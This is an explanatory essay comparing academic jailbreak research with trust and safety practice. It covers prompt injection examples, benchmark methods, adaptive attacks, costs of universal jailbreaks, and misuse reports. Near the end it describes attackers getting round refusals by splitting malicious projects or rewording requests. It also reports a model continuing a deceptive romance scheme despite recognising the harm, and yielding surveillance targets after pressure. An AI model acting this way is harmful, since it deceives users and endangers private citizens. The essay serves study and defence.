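# Academic jailbreaking research and the practice of trust and safety teams

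## What jailbreaking researchers and trust and safety teams do

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as helping with a weapon or a fraud. The models are nearly all large language models, which respond to written input (the prompt) with text, code and, increasingly, actions such as clicking through a website. Researchers and trust and safety teams work on jailbreaks for rather different reasons. Researchers, many of them at universities, invent or collect jailbreaks, measure how often they work and publish the results. Trust and safety teams write a service's rules, detect and investigate abuse, and act against the accounts responsible. For them, a jailbreak is one of several methods a fraudster or spammer might try.

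### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and red teaming

As a harmless example of a jailbreak, suppose a school sets up a homework chatbot to give hints but never the full answer to an exercise. A pupil asks for a short play in which a teacher reads the solutions aloud, and the chatbot writes it with the solutions included, breaking the school's rule.

Prompt injection means instructions hidden in or added to a model's input that override what its operator or user told it to do. For example, an online bookshop might use a model to read customers' reviews and suggest books. If someone posts a review telling the model to recommend a particular novel whatever the shopper wants, and the model obeys, a shopper looking for a gardening book gets the novel. The model has followed a stranger's instruction over those of the shop and the shopper. This is not a failure to refuse, because recommending novels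 is the model's job.

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a stranger's input gets mixed into a website's commands to its database. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using the term to mean jailbreaking. Under his definition, as reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application that joins its developer's trusted text to somebody else's untrusted text, whereas jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, draws the line differently in its glossary, which lists one form of prompt injection as a "direct prompting attack", meaning an attack that a system's primary user makes by querying it.

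Red teaming is attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. If the bookshop asks two testers to spend a week planting odd reviews before the site opens, and to write down what worked, they are red teaming it. They may use jailbreaks, prompt injection or anything else the shop allows. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, trace the practice to military war games, in which a red team had to think like the enemy and expose the flaws in a plan. Cybersecurity teams adopted it for simulated break-ins, and AI developers adopted it from them. Some developers also bring in outside testers. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and the evaluation group METR among the organisations that have tested Anthropic's models.

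The definition of a jailbreak can be hard to apply because it depends on what the developer meant the model to refuse. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for all its customers. According to Anthropic's statement, which Willison quotes, officials seemed to believe that someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow, non-universal"; a universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many harmful requests. The method amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed the government's report, said that Fable had refused to review deliberately insecure code for security issues but had then agreed to fix the same code. She thought the model was working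 as intended.

### A typical jailbreak paper

*Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) uses a set-up close to the standard one. It starts with three models, two from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. All three are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the files and run them without the developer's filters or monitoring. Such models suit laboratory work because they stay the same from one run to the next and the researcher has no account that a company could close.

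Researchers then need a list of harmful requests, which they seldom write themselves. This paper takes 100 from JailbreakBench, a public collection. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (2026) takes 520 from AdvBench, another popular collection, whose requests are short and plainly harmful in intent. One of the milder ones asks for a website that hosts pirated content. Researchers share lists because small changes in wording can change the result, which makes papers with different requests hard to compare. AdvBench was made to test whether a single attack string would work on many different harmful tasks, but later papers use its requests to test all kinds of attacks.

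People usually write the prompts on such lists to provoke failures rather than gathering them from ordinary use of a service, according to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, who interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets. The list also serves as a policy, because it determines what the model should refuse, and it can become outdated. In the experiments in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), some JailbreakBench requests succeeded without any attack, even on newer models, possibly because developers' current rules no longer forbid everything on the list. The study still counts every entry as something the model should reject, which is a reasonable simplification for comparing attacks.

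The researcher then transforms the requests. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the model each request in its plain form and in nine altered forms, all taken from earlier papers. The alterations change, for example, the opening instructions, the persona the model should adopt, the encoding of the text or the format of the answer. With 100 requests, this makes 1,000 prompts for each model. Many papers introduce a new transformation at this step as their main contribution.

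The judge is the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a successful attack. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes human reading as often the most faithful method, though it is slow and expensive and usually relies on one or a few annotators. Searching the answers for telltale phrases costs almost nothing but is highly unreliable. In most recent work, the judge is another language model with written grading instructions. In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, the judge is Qwen3.8-27B, which is also one of the three models under attack.

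Model judges agree with people fairly well, but the level of agreement varies. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reports how closely several judges matched human labels, using both accuracy and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The HarmBench project's judge had an accuracy of 82% and a kappa of 0.64 in one comparison, and 90% and 0.80 in another. A judge called ShieldLM had an accuracy of 69% and a kappa of 0.34.

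The last step is a division. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that the judge counts as successful:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attempts judged successful}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

If the judge marks 37 answers out of 100 as harmful, the rate is 37%. The figure depends heavily on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one family of attacks at 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with a model as judge. Still, the experiment can be repeated, which is an advantage over most trust and safety work. Another group can download the same models, list and judge, and check whether they get the same rate.

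### The work of a trust and safety team

Trust and safety work is older than chatbots. On the early web, site owners and volunteer administrators deleted abusive comments and blocked spammers as they saw fit. *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, from the professional association TSPA, reports that almost no technology company had a team for this work before the early 2000s. The name came into use between 1999 and 2010, and the auction site eBay adopted it early. TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety* explains that at eBay, "trust" meant trust among buyers and sellers and in the company, and "safety" meant keeping them from harm. The first teams dealt with fraud, phishing, spam and malware. Social media then brought an enormous volume of public posts, which led to content moderation as most people know it: written rules on speech, large staffs of reviewers, specialists for particular kinds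 of abuse, and software to find violations.

Companies had their own reasons for building trust and safety teams. In *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"*, Guarna (2026) links the rise of trust and safety at eBay to the corporate pressures it faced as it grew from a start-up into a public company, and interprets that rise as the end of an earlier hope that online communities would govern themselves. The legal scholars Citron and Waldman write that US technology companies for decades cited their moderation and safety features when resisting laws that would have held them accountable for users' abuse. TSPA's *About Us* puts the profession at more than 100,000 people worldwide. They include moderators, policy writers, fraud specialists, engineers and staff who answer requests from the police.

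Outsiders know far less about trust and safety work than about jailbreak papers. Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan (2023), in *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology*, explain that companies kept their internal rules and enforcement methods largely confidential. Staff had received threats, and companies did not want to teach offenders how enforcement worked or expose details of a user's account. They were also unsure how much coordination with competitors the law allowed. As a result, knowledge spread poorly, often through private mentoring or conversations over coffee.

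Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, ran workshops with 43 experts in child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams and violent extremism. In their account, jailbreaking belongs to the technical side of responsible AI, and trust and safety is the operational practice that complements it. They also describe hash matching, which shows how much older trust and safety work relied on the same material reappearing. Platforms keep hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known illegal or extremist material and compare new uploads with them. In early 2024, one shared database for terrorist content held over 2.3 million hashes. This method catches copies of known material but is much less useful against material that a model has just generated.

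Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a Safeguards team that includes people from policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The team begins with a written usage policy. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism or child safety then try difficult prompts on the models and compare the answers with the policy. These tests can also reveal problems other than deliberate misuse. Before the 2024 US election, one test looked at when Claude might give outdated information, and the company added a banner directing people with voting questions to a more authoritative source.

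Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a cycle that begins once a model is in use. Staff first detect suspicious activity through automated tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. They also watch social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums where offenders might talk. Investigators then review the activity to learn what the person was doing and how. Where the evidence allows, they attribute the activity by identifying who is behind the accounts. They then ban the accounts, use what they learned to change the policy, filters and product, and share the relevant parts with governments, other threat intelligence teams and the public.

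The company is describing itself, and the 2025 article ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs, so the account is best read as a description of how the work should run. Even so, an investigator clearly starts from something a real customer did and has to work out the intention, which may be obscure, while a jailbreak researcher starts from a request whose harmful intention is obvious.

### The safeguards around a commercial model

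A safeguard is any measure against misuse, and a commercial service combines several. A man might misuse a chatbot on a company's website, for example, by asking it for four hundred fake reviews praising his hotel.

The first layer is refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, so the refusal comes from the model itself. Anthropic's Safeguards team discusses with the training staff which behaviours to encourage, and it can ask them to adjust the reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The model may well decline if the man says outright that the reviews are fake, but it has little reason to decline if he just asks for a cheerful paragraph about a seaside hotel.

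An input filter checks the prompt, usually with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models and runs several at once, each to detect a particular kind of harm. When a classifier flags possible spam, for example, the system can add instructions that steer the model's answer. In a narrow set of cases, the system can stop the model from responding at all.

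An output filter examines what the model writes, so it can catch suspicious answers to prompts that looked innocent. Anthropic's research on "constitutional classifiers", which Willison quotes, describes a filter that reassesses the answer with every token (a word or piece of a word) and can cut it off partway through. Filters of both kinds have to use little computing power because they run over trillions of tokens. They also have to avoid false positives, innocent requests or users that a safeguard wrongly flags or blocks, which could annoy customers such as a hotel owner who wants honest help with his brochure.

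Trust and safety teams also monitor accounts across multiple exchanges. Four hundred reviews of the same hotel from one account are alarming, even if no single review is. For some high-risk uses, Anthropic has software summarise individual interactions and then analyse the summaries together to find abuse that is visible only across many interactions. Staff also compare an account's activity with typical patterns and look for unusual spikes.

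Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older statement, describes enforcement through rules and thresholds that trigger automatic action, with human reviewers for edge cases and regular audits of the classifiers. Penalties range from a warning to the loss of the account, and the company also tries to block fraudulent new accounts, since a banned user can otherwise sign up again. Other measures fall between a warning and a ban. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its testers concluded that spammers could use it, and the company prepared a way to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

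Only refusal training comes along when somebody downloads an open-weight model. The other layers belong to the service.

### Four questions

The two kinds of work can therefore differ on four questions:

- Who attacks? It may be a researcher working through a public list, or a hotel owner who wants more bookings.
- What do they attack? It may be a model running alone on a laboratory's machine, or a service with filters, account records and investigators behind it.
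- What counts as success? A judge can mark an answer as harmful although nobody ever uses it, and four hundred harmless-looking answers can add up to a fraud.
- What happens afterwards? The attack may end in a publication, a banned account or a better filter, and a finding that leads to the first does not automatically lead to the others.

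## The argument that research and practice have diverged

People who say that jailbreaking research has diverged from practice usually make one of three criticisms. Some say that papers study elaborate attacks that an ordinary fraudster would never bother with. Some say that many papers only report higher scores for exploiting a weakness that was already well known. Others doubt that the results are relevant, because an answer that a paper counts as a jailbreak may be harmless.

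A paper can be open to one of these criticisms but not the others. Suppose a researcher finds a fictional scenario that gets past a model slightly more often than earlier ones did. The attack is simple enough for anyone to type in, but it teaches nothing new. Another researcher might need a month and a lot of computing power to develop an attack that exposes a flaw nobody had suspected. The remedies can also conflict. If researchers turned to the simple tricks that circulate online, as critics of elaborate attacks recommend, they would probably write more of the role-play papers that critics of repetition want to stop.

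### Cheap attacks and elaborate ones

The complaint about cost is older than ChatGPT and comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of how to attack and defend programs that learn from data. A classic attack makes a program mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers usually find the change by computing gradients, which show how each small change to the input would affect the model's output. This normally requires full access to the model.

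Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, reported that researchers had written more than 2,300 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years. Almost 90% of the companies and government bodies in a recent survey said they were not equipped to protect their models. Anderson, who worked at Microsoft, attributed this partly to the organisations themselves. Most gave the security of their models little thought, and most of those that did worry about it did not know where to start.

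The following year, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) made the best-known version of the complaint. It argued that real attackers use simple tactics and that security staff had therefore not prioritised defences against the attacks academics study. Its authors came from two universities and three companies, including Meta. The idea grew out of a research seminar in July 2022, where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

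Apruzzese and colleagues found no case of an attack based on gradients in a public database of AI incidents. They also studied data from a cybersecurity company's working detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that trick people into handing over passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, most of which looked unlike anything in its training data. In a smaller set that the researchers examined by hand, the phishers had relied on old tricks, such as cropping or stretching a company's logo.

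A survey of 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Only three of those gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Papers on attacks tended to count queries, meaning requests to the system under attack, but this can be a misleading measure of effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit its solution and the winning team was the last.

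This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A subtle, successful attack might never reach an incident database because nobody would have noticed it. The authors ask on their slides whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues later took up the same problem in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, comparing the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks with the way organisations use AI.

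Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024), in *Attack Atlas*, brought the complaint to language models. Nearly all of them worked at IBM. They wrote that the field had "reached a divergence point": academics were investigating elaborate attacks and defences, while practitioners on a budget worried far more about attacks that are easy, likely and severe. Besides classifying attacks, they contrasted the habits of the two groups:

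| | Academic red teaming | Red teaming in industry |
|---|---|---|
| When testing stops | Often after one attack succeeds | Later, since testers expect some attack to succeed |
| Aim | A higher attack success rate than earlier papers | An estimate of real harm and of how likely the attack is |
| Harmful requests | Often a small sample from a public list, sometimes only 50 | Whatever would be harmful in the particular application |
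| Access to the model | Sometimes complete, which allows gradient-based attacks | Often only the ability to send prompts |

Budgets matter because a company has to repeat its tests whenever the model, its instructions or the documents it draws on change. A defence against one style of attack may also be nearly useless against another. In the IBM team's experiments, a filter called Llama Guard 2 caught 84% of the prompts in a set made with GCG, but only 3% of those in another set of jailbreak prompts. (GCG is a gradient-based method that can take 256,000 queries to produce a string of 20 tokens.) A smaller filter that the team trained caught 99% of the first set and 82% of the second, but it also flagged 29% of the harmless prompts in a collection of edge cases. The team relied on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that real attackers prefer cheap methods, so the evidence for that claim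 still came largely from phishing pages.

### Higher scores and new weaknesses

Rando, a researcher at ETH Zurich, made the complaint about novelty most bluntly in an April 2025 blog post, *Do not write that jailbreak paper*. He compared the field to the ImageNet competition, in which teams competed for small gains in accuracy at labelling photographs. He described the typical paper as taking models already known to be vulnerable to some method, changing the method slightly and reporting a 5% gain. Researchers keep inventing fictional scenarios for harmful requests, although they already know that role-play can work. They seem to have little use for such refinements themselves, since they still test defences with the original GCG attack rather than its slightly better successors.

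Rando's counterexample is the buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an attacker write more data into a piece of memory than it can hold, overwriting what lies next to it. After a famous article explained how to exploit the flaw, researchers did not publish hundreds of variations. The later work that mattered either found fundamentally different ways of exploiting it or defended against it. In the version published by ICLR Blogposts, Rando likewise asks for papers that break a defence with some claim to robustness, find a new kind of weakness, or examine a new kind of product, such as a model that takes images as well as text.

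Rando wants researchers to take on harder targets, and even an elaborate, expensive attack would easily pass his test if it exposed a new weakness. He argues from examples and does not count papers, so his post cannot show how much of the literature is repetitive. He reports his colleagues' objection that incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may one day lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees but would rather see those people work on more promising problems.

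His case has since grown stronger, because AI can now make many of the small improvements. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new gradient-based attack algorithms. Against one of OpenAI's open-weight safety models, these reached success rates of up to 80% on a set of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with at most 50% for existing algorithms. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defence. If that is right, a slightly better attack is still useful for testing defences, but it hardly needs its own paper.

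### Jailbreaks that may do no harm

Ivan Evtimov questioned the relevance of much jailbreaking research in *How (not) to hack AI?*, an invited talk on 19 July 2025 at the *DIG-BUGS* workshop of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. He accepted that the study of worst-case attackers with advanced methods "has its place", but objected that it had taken over a disproportionate part of the literature, with little thought about whether the resulting jailbreaks mattered for safety.

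He argued that the research had failed in two ways. First, researchers had mostly ignored attackers who work through a conversation over several turns, although he considered such attackers very common. Second, success rates often reflected a change in how models respond. Developers have moved away from disapproving refusals, so a model may now give a careful answer to a sensitive question. A benchmark that treats refusal as the correct response will score that answer as a successful attack.

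Other researchers have noticed the same problem with scores. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) observes that many judges count anything other than a refusal as a success, even when the content is harmless. The IBM team gives the example of a model that answers a request for malware with nonsensical code, which may count as a jailbreak but threatens nobody. Nguyen and colleagues measured huge differences between judges, which also suggest that the scores are unreliable.

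Some prominent tests still leave out longer conversations. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), published more than a year after Evtimov's talk, assumes an attacker who sends a single prompt and explicitly excludes attackers who adapt over several turns. Sending a single prompt takes few resources and is realistic enough, so the complaint about resources doesn't apply to this benchmark, but Evtimov's still does.

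### Microsoft's lessons from 100 products

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the gap from inside Microsoft, which set up its AI red team in 2018. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Some were models, and others were complete applications that included a model.

The team describes every test with a threat model in five parts: the system, the actor whom the testers imitate, the actor's tactics and techniques, the weakness that lets them succeed, and the impact. In the team's example, the system is an assistant that summarises a person's email, and the actor is a scammer who uses prompt injection by email. The weakness is that the assistant cannot reliably tell instructions from ordinary text, so it shows the person a malicious link. The impact depends on what happens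 after the person clicks, and could be the theft of their data. A typical jailbreak experiment covers the technique in far more detail but stops at the model's answer, before any impact.

The users that Microsoft's red team simulates need not be malicious. In one case study, testers played people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who spoke of self-harm, and held multi-turn conversations with a chatbot. The risk was that the chatbot would respond badly to a vulnerable person, and it is not obvious how an attack success rate could measure that. The red team was writing guidelines for such tests with Microsoft's researchers and with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that most AI safety research assumes a hostile user, but that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user encounters it by accident.

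Another of their case studies concerned a security flaw that refusal training would not have prevented. A video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common piece of video software. Without tricking a model, an attacker could have uploaded a specially made file and reached the service's internal resources. The developers updated the software and cut it off from the network.

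Microsoft's team agrees with Apruzzese and colleagues about the resources attacks require. Its testers found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Gradient-based methods need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial services do not give. The team also notes that handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than computed strings do. It advises testers to start with the harm a system could cause and work backwards to the attacks that might lead to it.

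Offenders may not choose the same methods as a salaried red team. The team also draws on academic work. Its open-source testing tool, PyRIT, includes automated attacks from research papers, and the team regards benchmarks as a useful complement to red teaming because they make models easy to compare.

### The complaint about cost, step by step

Microsoft's experience supports parts of the complaint about cost, but the complaint combines several claims that need different kinds of support:

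1. Real attackers mostly use cheap, simple methods. (Empirical)
2. Academic papers mostly study elaborate ones. (Empirical)
3. Defenders cannot afford to prepare for every attack. (Empirical)
4. Cheap attacks do more expected harm in total than elaborate ones. (Empirical)
5. Defenders should deal first with the attacks that do the most expected harm. (Value judgement)
6. Researchers should study what defenders need now. (Value judgement)

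Conclusion: researchers should shift their effort from elaborate attacks to cheap ones.

Few people would dispute that defenders have limited budgets. The claim about real attackers is plausible, but it rests mainly on the phishing study, company testers' experience and what people see on forums. Zenity Labs, in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, complains that researchers mostly observe themselves and lack insight into how attackers target AI systems in the real world. Zenity is a security vendor with an interest in the matter, but if it is right, nobody can be very sure which methods attackers prefer.

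This description of academic papers was more accurate in 2022 than it is now. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), for example, assumes an attacker who can only send text and read the replies, and it covers attacks such as role-play and hypothetical questions. Gradient-based work continues, as *Claudini* shows, so the literature now includes both kinds of research.

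The claim about expected harm is much harder to establish. For any kind of attack,

$$\text{expected harm per year} = \text{successful attacks per year} \times \text{average harm per success}$$

If simple frauds succeed 5,000 times a year and cost victims $200 each time, they do $1 million of harm a year. An elaborate attack that succeeds once in a hundred years and does $500 million of damage has an expected harm of $5 million a year. These figures are invented, but they show that simple attacks can be far more common and still do less harm overall.

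The critics seldom state the last premise, that researchers should study what defenders need now. Without it, the conclusion does not follow, because an attack that a company can rightly ignore this year may still be worth studying at a university.

### The case for studying the worst case

Rare attacks can be the most harmful. Rando and colleagues distinguish between average-case progress, where a model resists more of the attacks it faces, and worst-case progress, where it resists even the best attack. They see some average-case progress but hardly any worst-case progress, and they expect the rare successful attacks to matter more as models become more capable. The IBM team concedes part of this, writing that companies still have to evaluate unlikely but severe events for regulatory and ethical reasons.

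Some companies already work on severe attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, designed to stop universal jailbreaks in commercial use. Leaving severe attacks to whoever has time may not work. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers with little time kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce, so the harder ones could go untested.

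This reply is strong where the harm would be catastrophic, as with help in making a biological weapon. It gives little support to a paper that tests an expensive attack on a request for a website of pirated films. Few film pirates would pay for the computing time, and the danger of biological weapons doesn't make the paper's result important.

Microsoft's team says simple methods are popular because most models can be jailbroken with little effort, so nobody needs a more demanding attack. Attackers may therefore prefer simple methods only while defences remain weak.

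Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Developers had usually tested such defences against fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences against prompt injection, the success rate was as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks and above 95% with an adaptive attack. Image researchers had already found the same problem. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports successful attacks on seven of the nine defences it examined from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

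A low success rate against older attacks is therefore poor evidence that a defence will hold. But Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how hard it was to break. Their results don't show what an attack would cost a company's attackers or whether anybody would pay for it. In a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based attacks on language models still unreliable. They agree with Apruzzese and colleagues on that narrow point.

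By July 2026, cheap attacks had stopped working on some models but not on others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) combined 67 fairly accessible techniques to search for universal jailbreaks, defined as combinations that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Finding one through random combinations cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even when experts chose the combinations.

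The tests left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. Someone determined to break the two stronger models might well need such attacks, which are the kind that elaborate papers study. Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead look for a weaker model. As long as a capable model with poor safeguards is available, better defences elsewhere may lead attackers to switch models rather than become more sophisticated.

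Another reply is that early academic work established that refusal training is fragile. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando credits the first jailbreak papers with showing that changing the input could defeat a model's refusals, and later ones with showing that computed strings could carry over from one model to another. GCG, which computes such strings, is an elaborate attack, so a rule against elaborate attacks would have excluded one of the field's main discoveries. The IBM team also expects that some attack will always succeed, which would be odd if refusals had proved reliable.

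Practitioners still draw on this work. Timm and colleagues took many of their techniques from published papers, along with public code and online forums. They expected exact copies of published prompts to do poorly because developers patch them, so they wrote new prompts that used the same mechanisms. This supports research that finds new mechanisms, but not another paper showing that a known mechanism works slightly better in a new form, so Rando's complaint about novelty still applies.

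Finally, research can rightly look years ahead. Rando and colleagues give two valid reasons for studying attacks, to find weaknesses in real systems and to advance scientific understanding. They ask authors to say which one a paper serves. An artificial but exact problem may be best for advancing understanding. Image researchers, for instance, often allow an attacker to change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. A real attacker has no reason to respect that limit, but it lets researchers compare methods and measure progress. *Claudini* adds a practical reason for looking ahead. If AI agents can devise attacks, elaborate attacks may soon require much less human expertise and labour than they do today.

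Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a decade of work has not solved the pixel problem, and they warn that another decade of research on language models may bring no meaningful progress either. Researchers could also claim future usefulness for almost any paper. Such claims would be easier to judge if researchers declared each paper's purpose, as Rando and colleagues request. Researchers writing for science need not show that criminals would use their attack, but those who claim to address real misuse should give some reason to think criminals would.

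## Who misuses AI models, and how this compares with the attackers in papers

The standard jailbreak experiment implies an attacker who works alone, uses one model, and wants an answer to one obviously forbidden request. This attacker has no stolen account and no victim. If the model refuses, the attacker tries again as often as the researcher's computing budget allows, because nobody closes the account. Papers differ in how many tries they allow. The attack ends when a judge marks an answer as harmful.

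Companies that run AI models can look at what attackers did before losing their accounts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now publish some of what they find.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Most company reports describe a few striking cases, but Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, went through 832 accounts and counted what their owners had done. Anthropic's automated safeguards and threat intelligence staff had found the accounts, and the company had banned them all between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. The 832 are not a random sample, because Anthropic investigated and banned other accounts in the same year and the study kept only those with enough detail about the malicious activity to classify it.

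For each account, the team wrote a summary of the activity, picked out the techniques in it and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of the methods cyberattackers use. ATT&CK sorts techniques under 14 tactics, or immediate aims, such as getting into a network or stealing data. This produced 13,873 observations, about 17 for each account, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. One account can appear in several rows of this table:

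| What the person used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing attack tools, nearly always malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 55% |
| Moving from one computer to others in the same network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks and used other means for any work inside a victim's network. The median account used Claude for 16 different techniques, so its owner was working on a whole project and would have had limited use for a single forbidden answer, even to a request for malware that could easily be on a jailbreak researcher's list of test prompts. Four in five used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software.

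Jailbreak researchers would want to know how many of these people needed a jailbreak. The study's 13,873 observations cannot show this, because ATT&CK covers what attackers do to their victims and not how they get a model to help.

### A risk score that adds instead of multiplying

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines how threatening the person appears, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential damage.

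$$\text{risk score} = \text{threat profile} + \text{model's contribution} + \text{impact}$$

Security specialists traditionally treat risk as threat × vulnerability × impact. They multiply the factors because an attack fails if any one is missing, and the risk should then be zero.

Multiplying scores makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, but it would hide cases that Anthropic wants its staff to see. Suppose a beginner playing with a coding agent makes a program that can spread between computers, without meaning any harm. If the three parts score 0, 30 and 20, their product is 0 and their sum is 50. Multiplying would also give a score of 0 to someone who plainly set out to build malware, if investigators had found no victim yet.

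The score measures how concerning a case is. Because it is a sum, it does not predict whether an attack will work, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Expected harm, by contrast, is zero for an attack that never succeeds. Adding also means that a careless beginner and a determined criminal can get the same total.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping people carry out more dangerous operations. They also point out that observations of account discovery, which usually means an attacker is already inside a network, rose by 8.9%, while tool development fell by 12%.

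They concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. It could have contributed in two ways, because Anthropic's classifiers help to find the accounts and also feed into the score. The most common techniques hardly changed, and the median stayed at 16. A rising share also means only that the mix in the sample changed, not necessarily that there were more attackers.

Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score, so that they would not be comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. This means skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques a person used had a similar correlation, 0.27. People who used Claude to move through a network they had already broken into had higher risk scores, averaging 56.4 against 46.8 for the whole sample.

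The highest-scoring attacker was the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025. The group scored 100, although dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many techniques as its 30. Unlike those accounts, it had set up Claude Code to run large parts of the campaign without human intervention, which ATT&CK has no category for yet.

On this evidence, a sophisticated attacker is not necessarily a dangerous one. But the sample contains only people Anthropic caught. If the most skilled attackers are also the best at hiding, the sample leaves them out, and leaving out one end of a range usually makes a correlation look weaker.

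### Requests that look harmless

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, ranging from fraud and propaganda to weapons, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose notable or new cases and warns that they are not typical. Even so, many depended on requests that would look dull on a researcher's list of test prompts.

A China-based studio, for example, used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and then to chat with their users under invented personas. The studio advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep messaging. Claude ran about three in four profiles. Gig workers ran the rest and handled video calls, which might otherwise have exposed the deception.

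Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. Its instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. In a few cases, including some where a customer had disclosed a serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but carried on. A jailbreak benchmark would have nothing to score in these exchanges, because developers do not generally train models to refuse to play a character.

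Claude did refuse other people, and Anthropic describes in general terms how they got around the refusals. The most common method was to split up the work. For example, Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests from an Iranian who was building surveillance malware, but the safeguards worked less consistently once this person broke the project into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over later, smaller sessions.

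A group in northern Yemen did much the same with rocket guidance software, and also hid what the software was for. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

Some people responded to a refusal by asking again in different words. When Claude objected to parts of a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, its operator negotiated milder wording and kept building the platform. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to write a report on people likely to cause unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets.

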